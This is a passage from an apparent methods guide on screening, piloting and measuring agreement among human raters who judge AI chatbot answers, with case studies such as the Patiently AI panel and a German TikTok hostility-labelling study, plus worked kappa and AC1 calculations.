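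*Eyewitness identification performance is not affected by time-of-day optimality* screened Mechanical Turk workers with a questionnaire presented as an independent survey about how sleep habits affect eating and caffeine consumption. Only workers who qualified could see the main experiment.

Bell and Gift's two rounds of data show how much people can learn from an immediate rejection. In the first round, a wrong answer about saluting ended the survey at once, and the share of respondents who passed the question but described impossible careers rose from 15.4% to 65.9% during the round. The researchers suspect that people shared the answer, tried again from other devices or used bots. In the second round, the survey continued for a while after a wrong answer, so respondents couldn't tell which question had excluded them. The share who failed the question rose from 30.6% to 62.7%.

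These figures also show how much less reliable a knowledge test can become. Only about 23% of those who passed the saluting question in the first round also passed the check of their careers, compared with about 57% in the second. But the two rounds also used different suppliers of respondents, so hiding the test may not explain the whole improvement.

Hidden screening costs money because the team has to pay everyone who answers. If 2% of the pool are clinicians, the team needs 50 answers on average to find one. At one minute each and $12 an hour, that is $10 per clinician before fees, or $40 for a profession that makes up 0.5% of the pool. The method also can't remove careless answers. If one non-clinician in 200 clicks "nurse" by mistake, about a fifth of the self-declared clinicians in this example won't be clinicians.

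Decoys like the made-up health conditions in *MTurk Misrepresentation* can catch some false answers. In *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”*, Hays, Qureshi and colleagues (2023) tested whether excluding people who report such conditions improves health data. A list of occupations or qualifications could likewise include an invented one.

### The panel that judged Patiently AI

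Patiently AI is a mobile app that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite clinicians' notes in plainer language. The user chooses a tone and a reader (a child, teenager, adult or carer). *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, August 2026) evaluates the app. Its abstract reports that 15 healthcare professionals reviewed the app's output and that 87.3% of the explanations were "assessed as clinically safe".

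GPT-4o wrote the ten artificial notes, which covered conditions such as diabetes and cancer. Lamb, a medical writer, checked that they were plausible, but no practicing clinician verified them independently. The app produced 210 explanations by running each note three times for each of seven combinations of reader and tone. Lamb then picked ten explanations for the safety review, covering a range of readers, tones and illnesses.

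The reviewers came from Lamb's professional network and from Prolific, but the paper doesn't report how many came from each. On Prolific, Lamb used the occupation filter for healthcare professionals and then asked reviewers about their background and years of experience. The paper acknowledges that nobody checked their credentials. By their own account, four of the 15 were medical writers and four were doctors (two general practitioners and two medical specialists). The others were two clinical researchers, a pharmacist, a physiotherapist and three "other healthcare professionals".

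Each of the 15 reviewers saw all ten explanations next to the original notes and said whether each contained anything clinically unsafe or misleading. Of the 150 ratings, 131 (87.3%) were "no". The paper's discussion treats this share of ratings as a share of explanations, referring to "the remaining 12.7% of outputs", which is impossible with ten explanations. Nine of the ten explanations drew at least one flag, but none drew more than five. All ten were therefore safe by majority vote, though only one was safe if any flag counts.

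How to interpret the flags depends heavily on which reviewers raised them. Five reviewers objected to a reassuring explanation, written for carers, about falls caused by a drop in blood pressure on standing up. The explanation probably has a serious fault if these five were the four doctors and the pharmacist, but the objection may concern the wording if they were medical writers and researchers. Lamb's paper doesn't break the ratings down by profession. The four doctors gave 40 of the 150 ratings, and the published totals would allow anywhere from none to 18 (45%) of those 40 to be flags. Lamb reports agreement among the reviewers of 0.72 on a statistic called AC1, but that figure doesn't show which professions raised the flags. Lamb has put the raw data online, so a breakdown may be possible.

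The panel still provides useful evidence. Reviewers had the original note beside each explanation, so much of the work was careful comparison, which medical writers do for a living. A reader without a medical license can see whether the app left out a dose or added advice, and six of the 19 flags concerned general advice that wasn't in the note. Such a panel's high ratings for clarity, 4.53 out of 5 on average, are also believable. Eight other flags concerned simplification that could make an illness seem less serious than it is. Whether the reviewer is a doctor matters for these flags, because judging them requires knowing how serious the illness is.

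In a separate survey, 54 Prolific members compared notes and explanations for five of the cases and answered 98.1% of comprehension questions correctly. Lay people were the right raters for that purpose, although two-thirds of this group had a university education.

The study supports the view that people who work in or around healthcare mostly found ten selected explanations acceptable, and it gives a clinician 19 concerns to follow up. It can't be used to estimate how often the app's explanations are safe, because Lamb selected the ten by hand from artificial notes. It also doesn't show that doctors consider them safe. Lamb could have afforded better screening, by looking up the licensed professionals from the network in public registers and recruiting the others from Prolific's verified pool. At Prolific's recommended $100 an hour, an hour's review by 15 clinicians would cost $1,500 before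 fees.

### Raters given work outside their field

Even careful screening doesn't help if raters later get items they know nothing about. Contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, rate answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. They could previously skip prompts they lacked the expertise to rate. In December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, they received new guidelines: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip prompts that were missing much of the information or that involved harmful content requiring special consent.

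Engadget relied on a TechCrunch story, and TechCrunch had seen the internal guidelines. Google explained the new wording and didn't deny it. It said raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms. The second point doesn't help much with evaluation, because a measurement based on uninformed ratings can still be wrong.

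The new rule is defensible if the people who analyze the ratings use the notes. A contractor who can't judge a chemotherapy dose can still see that the answer is badly organized, and Google can count the rating for organization and ignore the one for accuracy. If the analysts average all the ratings together, the notes are useless. The published reports don't show whether Google used the notes or averaged all the ratings.

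The old rule had a weakness too, because it relied on raters to notice what they didn't know. A rater who has never seen code will skip a question about it, but the lay raters in the warfarin example would have seen no reason to skip.

Reports from 2025 describe similar conditions. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, drawing on a Guardian investigation, describes a rater who worked under pressure on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. GlobalLogic's raters earned $16 to $21 an hour. The Guardian's article, reproduced in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, also describes a worker whose time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. Tom's Hardware reports that GlobalLogic also had a "super rater" program, whose members needed a master's degree or a doctorate. However,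 an advanced degree in one field, such as history, doesn't qualify a rater to check answers in another, such as cancer treatment.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, ran a program called "Bulba Experts" that was supposed to employ authorities in relevant fields to help train Google's AI systems. Futurism, summarizing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the program with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT. Having "experts" in a program's name doesn't show how its members were selected. The account also doesn't establish how many contributors lacked the expertise they were hired for, since some may have been qualified people who made little effort.

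### Selecting raters by performance

Strict credential checks also exclude capable people, such as a retired pharmacist whose registration has lapsed or a doctor trained abroad who has no license in the country where he now lives. The crowd workers in the study by Snow and colleagues matched experts on several language tasks without any credentials, while the three physicians in the German drug information study disagreed about errors despite their medical qualifications. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review, cautions that overly strict exclusion can distort a study's findings and that the cases researchers flag sometimes make the sample more diverse.

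A team could instead test people on answers it already knows to be safe or dangerous, and admit anyone who does well. The test needs to include enough dangerous answers, and the team should score those separately. If nine in ten test answers are safe, someone who marks everything "safe" scores 90% overall.

The test also needs more than a handful of dangerous answers. Suppose it has ten, and candidates must spot eight to pass. Someone who normally spots 90% of such answers will pass 93% of the time, but someone who spots only 60% will still pass 17% of the time. With 20 dangerous answers and a pass mark of 16, those pass rates become 96% and 5%. Allowing repeated attempts undoes much of this improvement. With three tries at the shorter test, the weaker candidate passes 42% of the time, even if the questions are new each time. Wessling and colleagues point out that people can retake an online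 screening survey by deleting their browser's cookies or switching browsers.

Credentials still matter when raters take performance tests, because someone qualified has to decide which test answers are dangerous. A pharmacist can check a drug interaction in a reference work. But cases like that of the feverish four-year-old don't belong in a qualification test, because accepting only one "correct" answer would select raters who share the test writer's attitude to risk.

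How much weight to give a license also depends on what the team wants to claim. If it wants to write that physicians judged 90 of 100 answers safe, it must verify that the raters are physicians. If it wants to claim that its raters can spot dangerous drug combinations, a good test is better evidence than a license, and the team can accept anyone who passes, including patients. If it wants to claim that the chatbot's answers are medically safe in general, it's best to require both, because a test can't cover every possible danger and a license doesn't show that its holder rates carefully. Prolific calls credentials "only the starting point" and says it also assesses how well clinicians evaluate AI. A buyer should ask to see the items in that assessment and the pass mark.

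## Pilots: testing the rating task before the main study

Even well-chosen raters produce poor ratings if the instructions are unclear or an answer lacks the information they need to judge it. Teams run a pilot, or small trial, to find these problems before the main study.

### How a pilot differs from other trial runs

*Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), a manual for marking up Chinese court decisions, states that the purpose of a pilot is to show whether people can follow the instructions, which labels they disagree about and which rules need more work, "not to generate usable data". If the pilot goes badly, the team changes the task.

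Calibration trains raters through practice with feedback. In *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), 26 medical students rated AI answers to patients' questions about their hospital stays. A physician reviewed each student's first five ratings and corrected misunderstandings. Teams use a qualification test to decide who may take part, so they need settled instructions and known answers before they can score it. The first batch of real data counts towards the published result.

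One trial run often serves several of these purposes. In *MiraMind* (2025), two psychiatrists each rated ten abstracts, both to refine the label definitions and to make their judgments more consistent with each other. Doing both at once saves the psychiatrists' expensive time. But if the psychiatrists agree more afterwards, the team can't tell whether the definitions improved or the two just talked through their differences. If they only talked, a third psychiatrist with just the written definitions might disagree with both.

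A team that also uses its pilot as a qualification test may reject good raters for misreading a bad instruction. If the pilot is also the first batch of data, the team has a reason not to fix faults, because new instructions would make the ratings it has already paid for unusable.

### Running a pilot

Some faults in a rating task are visible in its guidelines before anyone rates anything. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of guidelines for human evaluation in which 77% had at least one of eight kinds of flaw, such as an unclear rating scale or no rule for borderline cases. It recommends checking for these flaws first, to save the experts' time.

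The team then chooses items for the trial batch, which *Thomson* advises filling with varied and difficult cases. For the chatbot study, the team could use 50 answers that are not among the 100 it will report on. It might draw 25 at random and pick the other 25 for their difficulty, including answers about drug interactions, children's doses and symptoms that call for an ambulance. It needs the random half to plan the main study, because raters will disagree more on the hard cases than on the main study's answers.

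*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that at least two experts independently label a sample of texts (40 to 50, for example). With only two raters, however, a team can't tell whether a disagreement reflects one person's mistake or a real difference of opinion. Five raters per answer would be better, and they should come from the same pool as the main study's raters.

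Raters should also write down their reasons. The psychiatrists in *MiraMind* had to justify every score below the maximum. In the warfarin example, that rule would have produced no explanations, because the lay raters all marked the answer "safe". The team should therefore ask raters to explain some "safe" marks too, and have a pharmacist rate the same answers.

Next, the team sorts the disagreements by cause. Huang, Weinig and colleagues (2026), in *From Variance to Invariance*, studied how news articles explain inflation. In their pilot, they traced errors to instructions that left out necessary rules, to raters who misunderstood clear definitions, and to definitions that careful readers could interpret in several ways. They discussed the errors with the raters after each round, but did not measure how much disagreement came from errors and how much from legitimate differences. In the chatbot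 study, the sorting might look like this:

| What the pilot turns up | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Some raters object that the answer doesn't mention an ambulance, while others reply that every sentence is true | The instructions don't cover omissions | Add a rule and an example |
| One rater marks a correct answer "unsafe" because it is rude | The rater misunderstood "safe" | Show the definition next to the buttons |
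| Raters write that they can't judge a dose without the child's weight | The item lacks information | Show the whole conversation or add a "cannot judge" option |
| All raters accept ibuprofen with warfarin, but the pharmacist objects | The raters lack knowledge | Recruit other raters or give them a list of drugs to avoid |
| Two pediatricians accept different levels of risk | Legitimate difference of opinion | Keep and report both ratings |

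A pilot can also show that the items are poorly chosen. Huang and colleagues found that only about 10% of their sampled articles dealt mainly with the causes of inflation. They then sampled from years when inflation peaked and filtered the articles with a language model, which raised the share to about 40%.

After revising the instructions, the team should repeat the pilot with new items and new raters. Huang and colleagues used three economics students for the pilot and four others for the final round. By contrast, *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) used the same two co-authors as raters for all three batches. They discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines between batches, and their exact agreement on error type rose from 63% to 69% to 76%. The guidelines probably improved, but the raters also learned how each other thought. Testing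 how well the written guidelines work alone would require raters who hadn't taken part in the discussions.

The team can stop piloting when a round with new raters reveals no new kind of fault. Agreement need not be perfect, but the team should be able to explain low agreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples to refine its guidelines and then had five people rate each item. All five chose different labels in only about 1% of cases, which the paper takes as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of disagreement. This is weak evidence, because an unclear rule usually divides raters between two interpretations, which would produce three-to-two votes far more often than five different labels.

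*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) describes a health care pilot in which 15 clinicians evaluated 250 texts, images and videos, most of them made by AI. The clinicians gave 9,600 ratings and wrote 4,010 comments. Depending on the scenario, pairs of raters chose the same point on a four-point scale 31% to 53% of the time. When the scale was reduced to agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, they matched 59% to 80% of the time. Part of that increase is due to chance, since two people guessing at random would match 25% of the time on four options and 50% on two. The clinicians said they would use the rubric again, but all 15 were investigators in the study. Strangers may find it harder to use, so outsiders should take part in pilots too.

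The pilot should also measure how long the work takes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, suggested 20 to 30 minutes for a set of about 20 quotations, but raters took 35 minutes on average. A team that pays $5 for an expected 25 minutes offers $12 an hour, but if the work takes 35 minutes, raters earn only $8.57 an hour. Writing reasons slows raters down, so the team should pay pilot raters for the extra writing and time a final round in the same form as the main study.

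### What 50 items can show

If a fault affects 5% of items, the probability that a random sample of 50 contains it at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, compared with 64% for a sample of 20. The team may need to see a fault twice to recognize a pattern, and the chance of seeing it twice or more in 50 items is 72%. A fault that affects only 1% of items will be absent from most samples of 50, so the team should also deliberately pick rare and dangerous cases.

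Fifty items are too few to measure agreement precisely. If two raters agree on 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50)). With 200 items, it is still about 5.5 points. Small improvements between rounds can therefore be due to chance. In the study of learners' errors, the first two batches had 114 items each, so the rise from 63% to 69% is well within the margin of error. The rise to 76% in the third batch, which had 228 items, is harder to attribute to chance.

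### Planning the number of items and raters

With money for 300 ratings, the team could have three people rate each of 100 answers, one person rate each of 300, or ten people rate each of 30. The best choice depends on what the team wants to measure.

Suppose the team wants to estimate the average percentage of "safe" marks that the chatbot's answers receive. In the random part of the pilot, 90% of marks are "safe", and 40% of the variation in marks comes from differences between answers and the rest from the raters. If raters' errors are independent, 300 ratings will give a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points with 300 answers and one rater each, 4.6 points with 100 answers and three raters each, and 7.3 points with 30 answers and ten raters each. Rating more answers is better for this purpose, but a single rating is poor evidence about any particular answer.

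If the team needs a reliable score for each answer, it needs more raters. When one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, the study of diabetes advice, clinicians' overall quality scores had a reliability of 0.27 for one rater and 0.53 for the average of three. By the formula, reaching 0.8 would take 11 raters, or 42 for clinical accuracy alone, where one rating had a reliability of only 0.087. When reliability is that low, the team would do better to improve the question than to hire more clinicians.

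Low reliability also limits what researchers can learn about a model that predicts human ratings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) asked people how safe streets looked in photographs, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.138. A model's correlation with such ratings can be at most 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

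Comparing two AI systems requires a different calculation. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fit a statistical model to existing ratings and use it to simulate many studies that compare two systems using human ratings, with one system slightly worse by design. They vary the number of items and the number of ratings per item to see when a study would detect the difference. For many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item were not enough.

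In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended this method to categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They simulated budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings from five sets of real ratings. For every set, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, usually with more than ten raters per item. But the best way to divide the budget between items and raters depended on the measure. In the simulations based on safety ratings of chatbot conversations, comparing the systems by majority vote took 1,000 ratings with one rater per item, while comparing the full spread of opinions took 500 with 80 raters per item.

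With 80 raters per conversation, 500 ratings cover only about six conversations. The simulation makes the worse system a little worse on every item, but a real chatbot may answer most questions well and a few dangerously. Six conversations would probably miss those few. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other kinds of error or validate their results by collecting new ratings. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more than ten raters per item for capturing the range of opinion, but more items for comparisons based on the majority vote. A safety study meant to find rare dangerous answers should use more items, provided its raters can recognize the danger.

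These calculations also assumed that ratings of different items are independent, although the same people usually rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their datasets, groups of raters had judged online comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches in the simulation raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures, including accuracy. In the chatbot study, if the same three people rate everything, one unusually strict rater can shift the whole result, and adding more answers won't correct it. The team should spread the answers over more raters and record who gave each rating.

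### The German TikTok study

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) compares human and language model labels of hostility towards immigrants in TikTok comments from the official accounts of six German political parties. In a first pilot, ten raters from Prolific were asked only whether a comment was anti-immigrant. They agreed little more than they would have by chance (a kappa of 0.175). After reading the ratings, the researchers concluded that raters disagreed about where criticism of immigration policy became hostility towards immigrants.

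They therefore split the question in two. Raters first said whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. Eight new raters took a test of 50 comments. The researchers excluded one for failing attention checks and another for agreeing too little with the others on the second question.

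The remaining six rated the same 200 comments in a second pilot, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.49. In the main round, three of the six rated each of 950 comments, with an alpha of 0.43, and another 3,800 comments had one rater each. Most disagreement was about the second question. For example, all six agreed that "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" referred to immigrants, but they split four to two on whether it portrayed them negatively.

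The two-question form probably helped, but the rise in agreement from 0.175 to 0.49 can't show by how much. The raters had changed, the researchers had removed a person who disagreed with the rest, and the two figures come from slightly different agreement statistics. Randomly assigning new raters to the old or new form, with the same comments, would have isolated the form's effect.

The drop from 0.49 to 0.43 is small and could come from the different comments or from raters working faster. The researchers paid for one hour to rate the 200 pilot comments, or 18 seconds per comment. In the main round, they paid each person for three hours to rate about 1,108 comments, or just under ten seconds per comment. If the raters took longer, they earned less than the intended £9 an hour.

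Finally, an independent expert rated 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels and matched the majority on 88.3%. With a sample this size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 93%. The expert matched the majority on 96.3% of comments where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% where it was split. Labelling every comment "not anti-immigrant" would have matched the majority on 68% of the sample, so 88.3% is good but less impressive than it first appears. The expert also agreed with individual raters more than the raters agreed with one another, which supports using their majority vote.

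The check shows that the crowd applied the two questions much as one expert did. It can't show whether the questions define hostility well, because the expert answered the same ones. The researchers did not screen raters by political orientation, which may affect how people read such comments. Judging hostility also requires little specialist knowledge, so the result doesn't imply that lay raters would agree as closely with a pharmacist on pharmacy questions.

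### Early rounds as a source of filters and test questions

In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Mechanical Turk workers used a tweet and its picture to estimate how long the person who posted it would stay in a city. Based on what they saw in a pilot, the researchers admitted only workers with approval rates above 95% and required at least five seconds per task. A five-second minimum catches people who click without reading, but few others. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the ratings for failed checks or random clicking.

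Schroeder and colleagues used an early round to create test questions. Their raters assigned themes to quotations from community discussions about health and local politics. In the early round, 15 people labelled 19 quotations from one set of discussions, and 20 people labelled 20 quotations from another. The researchers took the quotations whose labels had the most agreement (13 or 14 of the 15 raters in the first set) and mixed them into the main task to test raters' understanding. Raters failed 11.6% of these tests.

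This works when anyone who understands the instructions can find the answer. In the chatbot study, it could produce a wrong answer key. If 14 of 15 lay raters call ibuprofen safe for the patient on warfarin, the question enters the test with "safe" as its answer, and a nurse who correctly marks it "unsafe" fails. A team should have someone with the relevant knowledge check every question it takes from a pilot.

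### How a pilot can mislead

A team that keeps only the raters who agree with it will get high agreement even if its view is wrong. Suppose 20 pediatricians rate the advice to wait until morning with the feverish four-year-old, and eight consider it unsafe. If the researchers think it is safe and drop those eight, the main study will show a consensus that doesn't exist among pediatricians.

Selecting raters for agreement with one another has a similar effect. Yu and colleagues removed the worker with the lowest estimated competence from each batch, recalculated alpha, and repeated this until alpha reached at least 0.6. The final average was 0.68. Because they estimated competence by comparing the workers' ratings with each other, this procedure can remove workers who disagree for good reasons as well as careless ones. The final figure describes only the remaining workers' ratings, and a new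 group would probably agree less.

Some of the apparent gain is luck. If 20 equally good raters each have an 80% chance of matching the answer key on any item, the best five on a 20-item pilot will average about 90%, then fall back to 80% on new items. A team can reduce these problems by fixing its exclusion rules in advance, basing them on attention or on facts it can look up, and reporting agreement both before and after exclusions.

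Tuning the instructions on items that later count as results also makes a study look better than it is. Suppose the team revises its rules until raters agree on 95% of the pilot answers, and the raters then agree on 75% of an equal number of new ones. Pooling the two sets gives 85%, but 75% is the better estimate for answers that nobody used to write the rules. The chatbot's score can change as well. If many pilot answers fail for not mentioning an ambulance and the team then decides that omissions don't count, the percentage of answers rated safe rises even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

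Hakimi and colleagues evaluated AI systems on 1,200 comments, including the 50 from their test and the 200 from their pilot. They had settled on the two questions before collecting these ratings, so reusing the comments is less serious than if they had tuned the questions on them. But they had excluded a rater for low agreement on the 50 test comments, which makes the other raters' agreement on those comments look better than it would on new ones.

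*PrionNER* (2026), which labels terms in medical abstracts about prion diseases, separates the stages better. Two people labelled 20 abstracts in a pilot and kept refining the guidelines while working on the training data. They then independently labelled 70 new abstracts, and the researchers measured agreement before the two discussed any differences. The same two people did every stage, so the result still can't show how well newcomers would follow the guidelines.

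*Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, a study of chatbot answers for patients recovering from orthopedic surgery, similarly piloted its chatbot prompt on scenarios outside the final set, then used the prompt unchanged for every question and model.

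## Agreement between raters: how it is measured and what it proves

Suppose two raters have marked all 100 chatbot answers in a pilot. They agreed that 90 were "safe" and two were "unsafe". They disagreed on the other eight, with each rater marking four of them "unsafe". The team can truthfully report their agreement as 92%, 0.29 or 0.91, depending on the statistic it chooses. None of these figures shows how many marks are correct.

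### The main measures

Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters rated the same. With more raters, researchers usually average it over all pairs. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance.

Chance-corrected measures compare the observed agreement with the agreement that a model of guessing would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

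The numerator is the raters' observed agreement minus the agreement expected under the guessing model, and the denominator is the largest value that difference could take. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement equal to the expected level gives 0, and lower agreement gives a negative number. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that the word "chance" can obscure that nobody observes the expected agreement. It is calculated from an assumption about how raters would behave if they were guessing, and the measures differ mainly in that assumption.

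Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. It estimates chance agreement by assuming that each rater gives each rating as often as they actually did, but without regard to the items. The weighted version, which Kumar and colleagues used for empathy ratings, counts close ratings on an ordered scale as partial agreement.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree. With three raters, a unanimous item counts as 1 and a two-to-one split as 1/3. The agreement expected by chance is calculated from how often the raters as a group used each rating.

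Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing ratings, and researchers can decide how much each kind of disagreement counts.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is used for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error.

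Gwet's AC1 is for categories, like kappa, but it assumes that raters guess only on some of the items.

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, compares these measures and others. This table is largely based on that comparison:

| Measure | Type of rating | Raters | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two, or an average over pairs | Includes agreement by luck |
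| Cohen's kappa | Categories; weighted form for ordered scales | Two | Often low when one category is very common |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories | Three or more | As for Cohen's kappa; also needs equally many ratings per item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ordered scales or numbers | Two or more, gaps allowed | Depends on how researchers weight disagreements |
| ICC | Numbers | Two or more | Exists in several versions with different results |
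| Gwet's AC1 | Categories; AC2 for ordered scales | Two or more | Can be high even when the raters' marks are unrelated |

Alpha and Cohen's kappa are not quite identical when two raters have sorted every item into categories, although James treats them as if they were. Alpha pools the two raters' marks, as Fleiss' kappa does, while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate, so the results differ slightly if one rater is stricter than the other.

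### Three results from the same ratings

These are the two raters' marks in the chatbot study:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Percent agreement is (90 + 2) / 100, or 92%.

For Cohen's kappa, the expected agreement is the chance that both raters mark "safe" (0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836) plus the chance that both mark "unsafe" (0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036), for a total of 0.8872. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also come to 0.29 here, because both raters marked the same number of answers "unsafe".

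For AC1 with two categories, the expected agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1128, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91.

Kappa and AC1 differ so much because unsafe answers are rare. If the raters had agreed on 46 "safe" answers and 46 "unsafe" ones, with the same eight disagreements, expected agreement would be 0.5 under both measures, and kappa and AC1 would both equal 0.84. As one rating becomes more common, kappa's expected agreement rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0.

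Kappa is low because the raters would have agreed on about 89 answers even if each had marked six answers "unsafe" at random, only slightly fewer than the 92 they did agree on. Statisticians call a low kappa despite high percent agreement the kappa paradox. Kappa is also unstable with so few unsafe answers. If one rater had changed a single mark, kappa could have risen to 0.42, with the raters agreeing on three "unsafe" answers, or fallen to 0.13, with them agreeing on only one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the original kappa runs from −0.07 to 0.65.

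### The dispute over AC1

Kilem Gwet, the statistician who proposed AC1, objects to calculating chance agreement from all ratings, as if the raters had assigned every one at random. He assumes that each rater guesses on some items, as if tossing a fair coin, and is certain about the rest. Nobody can observe the number of guesses, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the ratings are split. In the chatbot study, his formula implies guessing on about 23% of the answers, and the raters would agree by chance on half of those.

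Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that this model produces misleading results. They show that if one rater uses each rating as often as the other does, AC1's expected agreement equals the probability that they would disagree if their marks were unrelated. AC1 can therefore be high even when the marks are unrelated. Two raters who each marked six of the 100 answers "unsafe" at random would have an average AC1 of about 0.87. If they each marked six and never chose the same one, AC1 would still be 0.86, while kappa would be −0.06. By the same calculation, the Patiently AI panel's AC1 of 0.72 is about what its reviewers would have scored by flagging explanations at random at the panel's overall rate.

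AC1 does have an advantage in stability. In the chatbot study, the two changes that moved kappa to 0.42 or 0.13 would have moved AC1 only to 0.92 or 0.90. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations by Konstantinidis and others in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several forms of kappa. But a measure can also be stable because it hardly responds to what the team wants to know. Here that is mainly whether the raters find the same dangerous answers, and AC1 is almost the same for raters who sometimes do and raters who never do.

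Kappa's defenders don't accept that its low values are a flaw. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts Gwet's view with an earlier paper by Kraemer and others, which holds that high reliability is very hard to achieve when the subjects are much alike. In *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) explain the point with weighing scales. An error of half a kilogram matters little when weighing adults, whose weights range from about 50 kg to over 100 kg, but it makes the same scales useless for telling newborn babies apart. Kappa likewise measures how well raters distinguish the items in a particular sample, so it can fall when the sample is more uniform, even if the raters make no more mistakes.

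### Agreement on the unsafe answers

de Vet and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on each category separately. For the "unsafe" category, the team doubles the number of answers that both raters marked "unsafe" and divides the result by the total number of "unsafe" marks:

2 × 2 / (2 × 2 + 4 + 4) = 33%

The same calculation for "safe" gives 180 / 188, or 96%. When one rater marks an answer "safe", the other almost always does too, but when one marks an answer "unsafe", the other agrees only a third of the time. That is better than the 6% expected from random marks, but still poor agreement on the answers that matter most.

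The rule for settling disagreements between raters has a large effect on the result. If an answer counts as unsafe when either rater marks it unsafe, 90% of the chatbot's answers count as safe. The figure rises to 98% if both raters have to mark it.

Agreement on the unsafe answers is also very uncertain, because it depends on only ten answers. If the raters had agreed that one more of the ten was unsafe, it would be 46%, and if they had agreed on one fewer, 18%. To measure it well, the team needs a larger number of dangerous answers. It could have the raters judge an additional set of answers chosen because they are likely to be dangerous, and report the result separately from the chatbot's safety rate.

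The complete table of marks is more informative than any single statistic, and it takes only four numbers to publish. De Vet and colleagues constructed two such tables to imitate the results of a study in which rheumatologists looked for worsening joint damage in 46 pairs of X-rays. In both tables, the rheumatologists agree on 38 pairs. Kappa is 0.45 in the first table and 0.63 in the second because the rheumatologists report worsening in 80% of cases in the first and 37% in the second. Kappa also doesn't show agreement by category, which in the first table is high for worsening (89%) but low for its absence (56%).

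### Where the usual thresholds come from

Many papers describe their agreement statistic with a word such as "moderate" or "substantial". The words come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). It analysed the diagnoses of two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, who had sorted patients into four classes from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of 69 New Orleans patients. To discuss this example consistently, Landis and Koch divided kappa into named ranges, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

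*Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* sets them beside a later version by the statistician Douglas Altman:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good |

According to the same text, how much agreement is enough depends on what the ratings are for. A kappa of 0.5 may be enough to compare the average friendliness of two chatbots, but not to decide which of a chatbot's answers a patient may see. James cites Wong and others, who consider fixed thresholds too rigid for complex or subjective tasks and propose repeating the ratings to find out how much agreement a task allows.

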